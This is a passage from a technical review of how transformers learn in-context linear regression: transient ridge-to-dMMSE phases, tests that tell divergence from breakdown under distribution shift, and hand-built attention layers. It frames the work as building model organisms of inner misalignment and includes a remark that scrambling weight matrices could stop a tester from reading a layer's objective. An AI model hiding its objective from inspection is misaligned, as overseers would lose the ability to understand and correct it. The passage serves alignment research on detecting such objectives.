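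The four-layer network's threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Making that network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer network made no difference. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* similarly finds more memorization in networks with wider hidden layers.

### Ridge regression first, dMMSE later

The formula a network follows depends on the number of tasks, and for intermediate $M$ it also changes during training. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* first reported that the error on new tasks can fall and then rise again. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and named it transient ridge.

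The researchers trained two-layer networks with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, again in eight dimensions with up to 16 examples, but with noise variance 0.125. All runs started from the same weights. Each larger task set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones, so they could compare all the networks on a task that every training set included.

With up to 128 tasks, the fully trained networks behaved like dMMSE. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they fell between the two. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression during training and then moved to dMMSE. With very few tasks, they went to dMMSE directly.

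This change at a few hundred tasks is far below the 16,384 to 32,768 that Raventós and colleagues found, although both groups trained on a similar number of prompts. The networks differ in depth and width, and the two thresholds are also defined differently. Carroll and colleagues measured which formula a network resembles at the end of training, while Raventós and colleagues measured which way additional data moves it. A builder therefore cannot take a value of $M$ from either paper and expect it to work in another network.

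To explain why a less accurate solution comes first, Carroll and colleagues used a result from Bayesian statistics about regions of weight space. Let $u$ be the weights at a good solution, $\ell(u)$ their average loss in the form of a negative log-likelihood, and $c(u)$ a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. After $n$ training examples, the log-probability of the region around $u$ is, up to a shared constant and smaller terms,

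$$-\bigl(n\,\ell(u) + c(u)\log n\bigr).$$

If dMMSE has the lower loss and the higher complexity, the region around ridge regression is more probable as long as

$$\frac{\log n}{n} > \frac{\ell_{\text{ridge}} - \ell_{\text{dMMSE}}}{c_{\text{dMMSE}} - c_{\text{ridge}}} .$$

As $n$ grows, the left side falls towards zero, so dMMSE eventually replaces ridge. With made-up values of 0.001 for the loss gap and 50 for the complexity gap, the switch comes after about 670,000 examples. Halving the loss gap delays it to about 1.4 million. Adding training tasks shrinks the loss gap and should widen the complexity gap, and both effects lengthen the ridge phase.

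Carroll and colleagues estimated $c$ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. The estimate is low when many small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. For networks that ended up at dMMSE, it increased with $M$ and passed the estimate for ridge networks at about the $M$ where the transient phase appeared, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks, however, it stopped rising. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate dMMSE only incompletely. They also could not estimate the complexity of dMMSE for large $M$, because none of their networks reached dMMSE there.

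The formula describes Bayesian inference, which is a different process from gradient descent. The estimates therefore support the general idea that training trades loss against complexity, but they cannot predict at which step a particular network will switch.

### Predicting the behaviour as a weighted mix

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. With $g_D$ for the predictions of dMMSE and $g_R$ for those of ridge regression, its model of a network after $N$ training steps is

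$$f \approx p\,g_D + (1-p)\,g_R, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss of dMMSE is, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex dMMSE is. The exponent $1-\alpha$ is below 1 because networks learn less from each step as training goes on. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each predictor as a program with its data, compressed it with several standard tools and took the smallest file size. The file for dMMSE must contain all $M$ task vectors, so it grows with $M$. The exponent $\beta$ on the file sizes controls how strongly they count.

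The model has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and one set of values covers all the checkpoints of 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. The mixing weight $p$ correlated at 0.99 with the networks' measured relative distance between the two formulas, although the researchers had not fitted it to that distance. Removing any of the three parameters made the predictions worse.

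Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the step at which a network is halfway to dMMSE:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Since the exponent is greater than 1, this time should grow faster than the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap. The paper predicts that it grows faster than linearly in the number of tasks, and experiments confirmed this in a related problem, where a network predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn.

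The researchers ran the fits only on prompts from the training tasks and left new tasks to later work. This gap matters for a model organism because the mismatch with the intended objective appears on new tasks. A network with $p = 0.5$ on training tasks may not apply the same mix when the context matches none of them.

### Whether the ridge phase lasts

Both explanations imply that training on any finite set of tasks produces dMMSE, provided the network can represent it and training continues long enough. Raventós and colleagues concluded the opposite. They trained the four-layer network for 2 million steps instead of 500,000, and the threshold did not move. For numbers of tasks $M$ up to $2^{10}$, the step at which a network was closest to ridge regression grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$. On that trend, a network trained on four times as many tasks should reach this step only about 1.9 times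 later. In the longer runs, however, networks trained on more than $2^{10}$ tasks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that in networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, the distance from ridge regression fell throughout training, but the distance from dMMSE fell faster. The relative distance therefore moved steadily towards dMMSE, even though these networks still did well on new tasks after 100,000 steps. The researchers expect the distance from ridge regression to start rising if training continues long enough.

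Both observations can be true of the same network. Suppose its predictions are a mix of the two formulas plus an error unrelated to either, and that the two formulas are a distance of 1 apart. Early on, the share of dMMSE is 0.1 and the size of the unrelated error is 0.5. Later, the share is 0.3 and the error is 0.1. The distance from ridge regression falls from 0.51 to 0.32 and the distance from dMMSE falls from 1.03 to 0.71, while the share of dMMSE triples. A shrinking distance from ridge regression therefore does not show that the mix is shifting toward ridge regression, because the distance may shrink only because the unrelated error does.

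That weakens the argument from distances alone, but it does not settle the dispute in favour of dMMSE. The reply tested far fewer tasks than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found in different networks, and it did not use their method to check which side of the threshold its own networks were on. With a constant learning rate, the reply's networks tended to level off before reaching dMMSE. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes brought them closer, but small changes to the schedule could remove the effect. In the paper's formula, $N^*$ grows without limit as $\Delta L$ approaches zero, so the ridge phase could outlast any practical training run.

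Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons why a network might never move away from ridge regression, but reached no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to represent dMMSE accurately enough to compete, which fits their finding that smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds. Training may be too short. Networks may also become harder to change late in training, when many of their internal weights shrink to nearly zero. Or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian trade-off at all.

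The timing of the lowest error on new tasks is evidence against short training as the whole explanation. If networks above the threshold were only slow to move away from ridge regression, this minimum should come closer to the end of training as $M$ approaches the threshold. Near 256 to 362 tasks, it came at around step 29,000 of 150,000. But the data don't rule out a slow departure. With 512 tasks, the error was lowest at step 34,400, with more than 115,000 steps left, and the network still resembled ridge regression at the end. The later increase in error could therefore be the start of a long drift or a fluctuation on a flat curve.

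A better test would separately track the share $p$ of dMMSE in the best-fitting mix and the network's distance from that mix. If $p$ kept rising in networks trained on $2^{15}$ or more tasks, the ridge phase would be temporary. If $p$ levelled off near zero while the distance kept shrinking, the network would be converging to ridge regression.

### Two inner objectives from one training run

The transient phase is useful whatever the outcome of this dispute. With a moderate number of tasks, a builder can save one checkpoint when the network is close to ridge regression and another after it has moved to dMMSE. The two checkpoints have the same architecture, starting weights, training tasks and loss function, but follow different formulas. The runs of Carroll and colleagues show when to save the early one:

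| Training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Formula at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |

In the run with 128 tasks, the checkpoints from steps 14,700 and 150,000 would make such a pair. The early checkpoint is closer to the intended objective, and the late one is closer to the training loss. A researcher could use the pair to test whether a method that examines activations can identify which checkpoint has memorized its tasks.

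The early checkpoint needs careful measurement, because the lowest error on new tasks in a run does not guarantee a close match with ridge regression. With 16 tasks, the network starts to move away from ridge regression after 2,570 steps, when it may still be inaccurate in other ways. Runs with more tasks stay near ridge regression for longer and should give an early checkpoint that matches it more closely, but if the number of tasks $M$ is too large, the late checkpoint never reaches dMMSE. In these experiments, the largest number of tasks for which it did was 128.

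The other problem is that the late checkpoint has had ten times as many training steps as the early one, so a method that seems to detect memorization may only be detecting longer training. The network trained on unlimited tasks is a control. It should follow ridge regression at both checkpoints, so any difference between them comes from training time alone. A useful detection method would find a clear change in the run with 128 tasks and little or none in the control.

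### Heavy-tailed and mixed priors

A builder can also change the task distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large weights are rare but much likelier than under a Gaussian. The Student-t family is a common example, and its tails get heavier as the parameter $\nu$ gets smaller.

A heavy-tailed prior shrinks large weights less than a Gaussian prior does. For a single example with input 1, label 10 and noise variance 0.25, the posterior mean of the weight is 8 under a standard normal prior and about 9.9 under a Student-t prior with $\nu = 3$ and the same variance as the normal prior. Shrinkage keeps growing with the size of the weight under the Gaussian prior, but fades for large weights under the Student-t prior.

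In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) trained transformers on linear regression with Student-t priors of equal variance and tested them on tasks whose average was shifted away from zero. When every training prompt had a new task, the Gaussian prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed priors did better for large ones. When they limited the number of training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost this advantage.

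Azizian and Hasan's theory explains both results. An ideal predictor identifies a new task $w^*$ from $n$ examples with an error of at most roughly $\log(1/\pi(w^*))/n$, where $\pi$ is the density of the task prior. For a distant task, this bound is much smaller when the prior has heavy tails. But a finite sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains few large weight vectors, so a network needs more training tasks to learn to handle them. Combining heavy tails with few training tasks is attractive for someone who wants a visible mismatch, although they did not check whether their networks followed dMMSE.

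Mixing tasks of different kinds tends to remove a mismatch. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) studied networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard regression tasks, with smoother curves in the easy ones. They proved that a large enough transformer with enough training data approximates the posterior mean under the whole mixture. As the prompt includes more examples, the transformer's error falls at the best possible rate for the task's difficulty, even though the prompt does not state that difficulty.

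The guarantee also covers test tasks from a different distribution, but only if that distribution is close enough to the training mixture in chi-squared divergence. This divergence is infinite if the test distribution puts probability where the training distribution has none. A finite list of training tasks gives zero probability to almost every new task, so the guarantee does not cover new tasks when the model is trained on such a list. If even a share $\epsilon$ of the training prompts had fresh tasks from the test distribution, the divergence would be at most $1/\epsilon - 1$.

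The two-task example shows how much a few fresh tasks would change. Let a share of the training prompts have weights from a standard normal distribution and the rest have weights of −1 or +1, and again let every example have input 1 and label 0.5. The estimates under the full prior are:

| Examples | No fresh tasks | 1% fresh tasks | 50% fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

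As examples accumulate, a weight of 0.5 fits them so much better than +1 that the Gaussian part of the prior dominates the prediction. A fixed half-and-half mix of dMMSE and ridge regression, like the one in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* at $p = 0.5$, would give 0.74 after eight examples and 0.75 after 16. Longer prompts from new tasks can therefore show whether a partly memorizing network adjusts the mix to each context. A builder who wants the dMMSE mismatch to last through such prompts has to keep fresh tasks out of the training data entirely, because with only 1% of them, a fully trained network would correct most of its error within 16 examples.

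## Testing on inputs and tasks outside the training range

Training does not directly constrain a network's behaviour far from the prompts used in training, so a large error there can have two different causes. The network may still be applying the formula it used in training, but that formula disagrees with the right answer on the new prompts. This is a divergence, and it is evidence about the inner objective. Alternatively, the network may no longer be applying any formula, in which case the error is a breakdown and gives no evidence of an objective.

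In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent that walks to a red object once the doors are blue was already seeking red things during training, while an agent that walks into walls can no longer navigate the maze. The change in door color doesn't give either agent a new objective.

### Telling divergence from breakdown

Suppose the right answer to a shifted prompt is 10, and the ridge formula that matched the network in training gives 8. An output of 8.1 suggests a divergence because it is close to the ridge formula's answer, while an output of 3, which no candidate formula gives, suggests a breakdown.

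Over many prompts, the experimenter can take the squared prediction difference between the network $f$ and each reference estimator $g_k$ and divide it by the estimator's own mean squared prediction:

$$D_k(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[(f - g_k)^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[g_k^2\bigr]},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the shift. The division matters because larger labels make every difference larger. In a divergence, $D_k$ stays near its training value for one formula while that formula's own error rises. In a breakdown, $D_k$ grows for every formula on the list.

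Each formula has to keep the settings that fitted best on training prompts. If an experimenter refits $\lambda$ at every strength of shift, ridge regression can look like a good match for a network that follows no fixed rule. A network that matches none of the listed formulas also may not have broken down, since it may be following a formula that nobody included.

### Shifts that linear attention tolerates

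The clearest divergences come from single layers of linear attention, because one formula describes everything such a layer does after training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, from a suitable starting point, reaches the preconditioned step that Ahn and colleagues derived. If the training prompts have $N$ noiseless examples and inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the layer's estimate on a test prompt with $n$ examples is

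$$\hat w = \Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{X^\top y}{n}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{N+1}{N}\,\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}\, I .$$

This vector minimizes $\tfrac12 v^\top \Gamma v - \tfrac1n v^\top X^\top y$. Least squares minimizes the same expression with $X^\top X/n$ in place of $\Gamma$. The layer therefore has an exact inner objective, but it uses the input covariance of the training prompts instead of the inputs of the current prompt. The two matrices are nearly equal when the training prompts and the current prompt are long and their inputs have the same distribution.

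Zhang and colleagues used the formula to work out the effect of three kinds of shift:

- **Task shift:** the true weights or the labels come from a new distribution. The layer tolerates this. Even if the labels are not a linear function of the inputs, its predictions approach the best linear fit on long prompts.
- **Query shift:** only the query comes from a new distribution. The layer tolerates this too if the context is long.
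- **Covariate shift:** the context inputs come from a new distribution. The layer does not tolerate this. If every input is $c$ times as large, its predictions become $c^2$ times too large, while least squares is unaffected.

For example, a layer trained on 20-dimensional inputs with 40 examples per prompt predicts 0.66 times the right answer on very long test prompts with inputs of the usual size. On equally long prompts, its predictions are correct when the inputs are 1.23 times the usual size, and 2.62 times the right answer when the inputs are twice the usual size. A network that had broken down would be unlikely to become more accurate as the test moved away from its training data.

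Training on varied input distributions does not solve the problem for this layer. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues drew the variance of each input coordinate from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long prompts, the trained layer multiplies the true weight in each direction by a third of that direction's variance, so it is correct only where the variance is 3. Its inner objective is wrong even on most training prompts, because a single layer cannot adjust the matrix to the prompt.

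von Oswald and colleagues had already observed the same kind of divergence in experiments. They widened the range of the inputs, or scaled up the true weights, and compared a trained linear layer with one gradient step whose step size they had tuned on the training range. The two had the same loss at every scale. On wider inputs both did badly, because the step size was far too large there. Deeper linear networks likewise kept pace with the variant of gradient descent that had matched them in training.

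This was a comparison of losses, but the single layer's weights also matched the constructed ones, so its predictions must have matched too.

### Tasks in unfamiliar directions

Zhang and colleagues' layer handles new tasks because its training tasks pointed in every direction equally often. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, analysed linear attention trained on tasks whose weight vectors all lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace of $d$-dimensional space. Given enough data and long prompts, the layer forms an estimate from $X^\top y$ and projects it onto the subspace, discarding the part outside. The projection removes error when new tasks lie within the subspace, but when tasks can point in any direction, it removes a share $1 - r/d$ of the squared length of the true weights.

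Their error formula shows how much of the failure comes from the projection. The error on unrestricted tasks is 0.81 when $r/d = 1/4$, there is no noise, prompts are very long, and training uses more than $r$ distinct tasks and $4d^2$ prompts. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The projection contributes 0.75, a divergence with a known formula, and the remaining 0.06 disappears as the number of training prompts grows.

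The same may not be true of softmax attention. Takanami and colleagues also trained a one-layer softmax network, which also became more accurate on tasks within the subspace as $r$ shrank. But on unrestricted tasks, its error was higher than always predicting zero would give. Projecting an accurate estimate onto the subspace can't do worse than predicting zero, so something else must have contributed to the error.

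When the training tasks come from several subspaces, the span of those subspaces limits which new tasks the model can solve. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear attention in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Suppose half of the training tasks use only weights 1 and 2, and the other half use only weights 1 and 3. A task that uses weights 2 and 3 never occurs in training, but the layer can still solve it because it lies in the span. For tasks outside the span, the error depends on the angle between the task and the span.

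The exact posterior mean would do worse on that task. Its prior allows only the two kinds of training task, so as examples accumulated it would move towards the nearest vector of one kind or the other, just as dMMSE moves towards one of its training tasks. The linear layer does not have this problem because a single fixed matrix cannot represent a prior that limits tasks to one kind or the other.

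Most realistic shifts are less extreme: the training tasks vary a lot in some directions and a little in others. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a linear attention layer for any pair of training and test covariances. One term in the error measures the misalignment between the two covariances and is largest when the test tasks point in directions where the training tasks varied least. The general ridge formula behaves similarly because its penalty is strongest in those directions.

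The misalignment term also predicted how the errors of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention ranked across many test distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A simpler measure, which multiplies the test covariance by the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96. The misalignment term's high correlation suggests that the transformer neglects the same directions as the linear layer, but a formula can rank a model's errors correctly without reproducing its predictions.

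Letey and colleagues also found that adding training tasks can raise the error on badly aligned test tasks, presumably because the layer learns more precisely which directions to neglect. An error that grows with more training data is therefore not, by itself, a sign of breakdown. They report that when training tasks are few, a training distribution more concentrated than the test distribution can give a lower error than one that matches it exactly.

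### Failures of full-size transformers

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of a single input. In the simplest case, each task is a straight line, and they drew the training inputs, intercepts and slopes uniformly from −1 to 1. For the tests, they drew inputs from the same range but intercepts and slopes from a range $\sigma$ times as wide. Two examples determine a line, so least squares remains exact at every $\sigma$, and the network's error equals its squared distance from the least-squares prediction.

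| $\sigma$ | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Best line within the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 | 32.4 |

Kernel ridge regression, one of the paper's comparison methods, applies ridge regression to transformed inputs. Its error rises about a hundredfold across the table, as it must for any formula that is linear in the labels, because coefficients ten times as large make the labels and predictions ten times as large and the squared error 100 times as large. The network's error rises by a factor of three million, so the network can't be using least squares, ridge regression with any fixed penalty, or any fixed number of ordinary gradient steps, which are all linear in the labels.

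The factor is so large partly because the starting error was small. As a share of the error from always predicting zero, the network's error rises from 2% at $\sigma = 2$ to 65% at $\sigma = 10$.

Naim and colleagues conclude that the network has no general regression procedure. Their comparison leaves out one candidate, however, which is the posterior mean under the training distribution. The training prior gives zero probability to any coefficient beyond ±1. In the limit of very small noise, the posterior mean for a steeper line is the best-fitting line that the prior allows. On long prompts this cuts the intercept and the slope off at ±1, and the expected error is

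$$\frac{4(\sigma - 1)^3}{9\sigma}.$$

The last column of the table lists these values. The network's error is lower than them at every $\sigma$ above 1, so it does not follow this formula exactly, but the two curves have a similar shape. Much of the apparent breakdown could be a divergence caused by a bounded prior. Comparing the predictions directly would settle the question.

A second experiment avoids this ambiguity because its prior has no boundary. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions, drawing the true weights from a normal distribution. Least squares then gives exactly the best prediction, however large the weights. When they scaled the problems up tenfold, the network's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$, whereas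 the squared error of a formula linear in the labels would rise by a factor of only 100. A fixed number of gradient descent steps kept roughly the same precision. This is much better evidence of breakdown, although the researchers did not test whether the network was following some other rule.

Naim and colleagues trained a network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. Its accuracy fell sharply. The posterior mean would still be exact under any prior that includes the true line, so the network was not computing a posterior mean. It might still have followed a formula with the training inputs built in, as Zhang and colleagues' layer does.

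They also moved the query far outside the training range and left the context unchanged. The predictions levelled off at fixed values that hardly depended on the context examples. Every formula considered so far is linear in the query, so its predictions would keep growing. The model's behavior therefore counts as a breakdown under any reasonable list of candidate formulas.

### Two proposed causes

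Naim and colleagues trace the failures to two parts of the architecture. The first is the normalization that most transformers apply just before the final read-out, which limits the length of the last activation vector. For their 256-number vectors, the length is at most 16 before the learned scale and shift. A continuous read-out of a bounded vector produces only a bounded range of predictions, so the network must fail when the right answer lies outside that range.

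If the final normalization were the whole explanation, the network would be computing the right answer internally and the normalization would then be limiting its size. Removing the normalization from the trained network raised the error to 434 even on the training range, but that proves little, because the read-out had been trained on normalized vectors. A fairer test was to train a new network without the final normalization. It was just as accurate in training, but its error at $\sigma = 10$ was 36, somewhat worse than the original's 27. This may be because the prior is bounded, so training never rewards either network for estimating a coefficient above 1.

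The other proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few positions. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If the highest score exceeds the next highest by $\Delta$, every other position receives at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the top position, which is less than 1% when $\Delta = 5$. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of positions as $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$. When they drew queries from a range nine times as wide, this number fell to about 1.8 in the first layer. That is fewer than the four positions occupied by two examples, the minimum needed to determine a line.

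This measurement fits the levelling-off for distant queries well. It is less relevant to the table, where the coefficients changed but the queries did not. Flattening the attention weights to reduce the concentration did not help, whether the researchers did it after training or throughout. Replacing softmax with linear attention in the same 12-layer network gave an error of 30 at $\sigma = 10$, and a network with no attention reached 42. The failure therefore does not require concentrated attention, although concentration may contribute to it.

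### Why the linear networks behave differently

The networks that von Oswald and colleagues showed to match gradient descent outside the training range use only linear attention. These networks only add and multiply, so their predictions are polynomials in the numbers in the prompt. Two polynomials that agree exactly throughout a region agree everywhere, so a close match in training carries over to other prompts, though small differences grow with distance from the training range.

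Softmax, normalization and the hidden layers between attention layers are not polynomials. A network that contains them can match a formula closely on the training range but diverge from it outside that range. This would explain why linear attention alone did not fix the 12-layer network's behavior outside the training range, since the network still had its other nonlinear parts, and why von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match with softmax attention.

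Liu and colleagues proved a related limit: one layer of softmax attention with a single head cannot exactly square its input. Gradient descent consists largely of multiplications, and in their experiments even eight-layer transformers learned multiplication only to a squared error of about $10^{-6}$. They then trained two polynomial architectures to perform single gradient steps and applied the trained networks repeatedly. Under the same kind of shift, the error of these networks increased 10,000 times less than the standard transformer's. The training target changed along with the architecture, so the improvement cannot be credited to the architecture alone. Naim and colleagues' hybrid of a transformer and a built-in ridge solver also stayed accurate, its error rising only about a hundredfold at $\sigma = 10$.

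Full-size transformers can still tolerate moderate shifts in the input distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and tested them on inputs whose variances differed between directions. The networks did well when the average variance was still 1 and failed when it was 4 or 9. Training on varied input distributions helped, but those networks also did worse than least squares when the average variance was 9. The researchers compared errors, not predictions, so it is unclear whether the networks were diverging or breaking down.

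### An order for the tests

Before applying any shift, the experimenter should fit every candidate formula on training prompts, record each $D_k$, and freeze the settings. Test prompts should be no longer than training prompts. Zhang and colleagues saw errors jump when GPT-2 networks received more examples than in training, probably because the position embeddings for the later positions had never been trained.

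It makes sense to start with changes for which all the formulas give the same predictions, then move to changes for which their predictions differ. The table shows each formula's predictions for noiseless labels.

| Change | Least squares | Ridge regression | One gradient step | dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query doubled | Output doubles | Output doubles | Output doubles | Output doubles |
| Context labels doubled | Output doubles | Output doubles | Output doubles | Output stays within the range of the training tasks |
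| All inputs doubled, same true weights | Still correct | Shrinks as if the penalty were $\lambda/4$ | Ratio to the right answer rises fourfold | Moves closer to the best-fitting training task |

The first test should be scaling the query. Every formula in the table passes this test, so a network that fails it isn't following any of them. Larger inputs would then be useless for the later tests.

The next test is to scale the context labels. Naim and colleagues measure the response by dividing the average size of the outputs after scaling by the scaling factor times their average size before. The ratio is 1 for any formula that is linear in the labels. A ratio below 1 can mean breakdown, but it can also mean a bounded or discrete prior, so the experimenter should compute the posterior mean for the training tasks before deciding. Training on normally distributed tasks avoids this ambiguity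 because the posterior mean is then linear in the labels.

The next test changes the direction of the tasks but not their length. If training favoured some directions, the general ridge formula or the projection predicts which tasks the model will do worse on, and by how much.

Scaling all the inputs best separates least squares from a fixed gradient step, but it should come last because it alters every number in the prompt and is the change most likely to make the model break down.

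Each change should grow in small steps, for instance 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the training scale, and can stop once the formulas disagree by much more than the network's usual distance from its best match. How extreme a given factor is depends on the setup. With normally distributed tasks in eight dimensions, about one training prompt in 11,000 has a weight vector at least twice the typical length. In 20 dimensions, only about one in 250 million does, so most training runs would never include one.

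If the error follows the curve that one formula predicts and $D_k$ for that formula stays flat, the network has diverged. If every $D_k$ rises, the experimenter can keep the query and swap in a context from a different task. If the output barely changes, the network has stopped using its examples, but if it changes a lot, the list of formulas may be incomplete.

Many networks will probably follow a formula only up to some scale, so a claim about an inner objective should state the range where it holds. A model organism is easier to interpret if its mismatch appears well inside that range. Testing on new tasks after training on a small task set meets this condition, since the inputs and labels are of ordinary size, but testing with much heavier noise than in training may not.

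## Fixing the inner objective by construction

In most of the networks described so far, the formula came from training, and the experimenter had to infer it from the network's predictions. The experimenter can instead write the formula into the network as attention weights, as a layer that solves a regression problem, or as gradient steps in the program code. The objective is then known exactly at the start, but further training may change it.

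### Setting attention weights by hand

The easiest network to modify is the single linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues built to take one gradient step. In its general form, the step starts from a vector $v_0$ and arrives at

$$v_1 = v_0 + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - v_0 \cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The version described earlier had $v_0 = 0$. A nonzero $v_0$ goes into the matrix that selects the labels, and the query position then starts with $-v_0 \cdot x_\star$ in place of a label. The projection matrix, which multiplies by $\eta/n$, stays the same.

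One step does not reach the minimum of the squared error, but $v_1$ exactly minimizes another function of the context:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - v_0 \cdot x_i)(v \cdot x_i) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert v - v_0 \rVert^2 .$$

Changing one part of the layer changes one part of this objective.

**Ascent.** Reversing the sign of the projection matrix reverses the first term, so the layer moves away from the labels. On the three-example prompt from the first section, the zero vector has a squared error of 6.14. A descent step with $\eta = 1$ lowers it to 2.26, and an ascent step raises it to 13.52. On noiseless contexts that cover all directions equally, five stacked ascent layers with $\eta = 0.4$ leave the estimate 5.4 times as far from the true weights as it started.

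Choosing a nonzero $v_0$ turns the second term into a penalty on the distance from $v_0$. With equal coverage and no noise, the estimate is $(1-\eta)v_0 + \eta w$. Ridge regression centred on $v_0$ gives the same estimate when $\eta = n/(n+\lambda)$, which holds at only one context length $n$ for fixed $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

The attention layer cannot do this alone because another component has to supply the term $v_0 \cdot x_\star$. In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) supplied it with a linear hidden layer after the attention layer. They also trained six-layer GPT-2 networks on tasks whose weights averaged 10 in each of 20 coordinates. The loss was 0.013 with the usual hidden layers and 8.871 without them.

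**Weighted least squares.** Some recent models multiply the running sum inside linear attention by a number, called a gate, at each new position. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, proved that such a layer can take a gradient step on $\sum_i \omega_i (y_i - v \cdot x_i)^2$, where the weight $\omega_i$ is the product of the gates at all later positions. If every gate is one half, each example counts half as much as the next. This mismatch persists on long prompts. When every input is 1, the estimate is never more accurate than an unweighted average of three labels, however long the prompt is.

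The table shows each change applied to the same three-example prompt, with $\eta = 1$. In the last row, the projection divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, and the query's own gate is 1.

| Layer | Prediction at (1, −1) | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Descent from zero | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Ascent from zero | −1.03 | −0.90 |
| Descent from $v_0 = (0, 1)$ | 0.37 | 0.90 |
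| Descent with gates of one half | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The starting vector has an effect at (1, −1) but not at (1, 1), where the examples give enough information for a full step to replace it. The examples cover (1, −1) only a third as well.

With linear attention, these formulas hold on every prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only two matrix products have to match the construction. A builder could therefore scramble the individual matrices without changing any prediction, which would prevent a tester from reading the objective directly from them.

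The builder has to repeat the step to get closer to a true minimizer. When von Oswald and colleagues applied one trained layer repeatedly, its predictions diverged because training had tuned the step size for a single use. After they scaled each update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 repetitions. Solving the problem directly is simpler if the goal is ridge regression with an exact $\lambda$.

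### A ridge layer inside the network

In the transformer-ridge hybrid that Naim and colleagues tested under shift, a 12-layer transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 features, to which the researchers add a constant as a 17th. A final layer then uses ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.001$ to fit weights that predict the context labels from these features, and applies those weights to the query's features.

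Labels enter only through the ridge formula, so doubling them doubles every prediction, whether or not the features are trained. The hybrid was less accurate than the ordinary transformer on the training range, with an error of 0.0007 compared with 0.000009. Naim and colleagues add that in many applications nobody knows the right fitting method in advance, so it can't be built in. That objection matters less for a model organism, because its builder may want the wrong method.

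Larger models can also contain such a layer. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with up to a billion parameters, replacing each attention layer with one that solves a weighted ridge problem over the text so far. The layer finds the solution with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear equations. With no iterations, it reduces to gated linear attention, so a builder has to check that the solver has converged before relying on the ridge formula. In the billion-parameter model, a stopping rule that used about nine iterations on average performed as well as a fixed 30. Lowering the fixed number instead hurt performance more, especially late in a sequence.

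Building a solver into the network does not determine which regression problems it solves. Trained matrices compute the inputs and labels of each inner regression from the text, so the problems differ between parts of the network. In almost every layer of *MesaNet*, one or two attention heads had problems that became harder to solve numerically as the text grew, while those in the other heads stayed easy. The researchers describe the inner objectives, but not the optimizers, as discovered by training.

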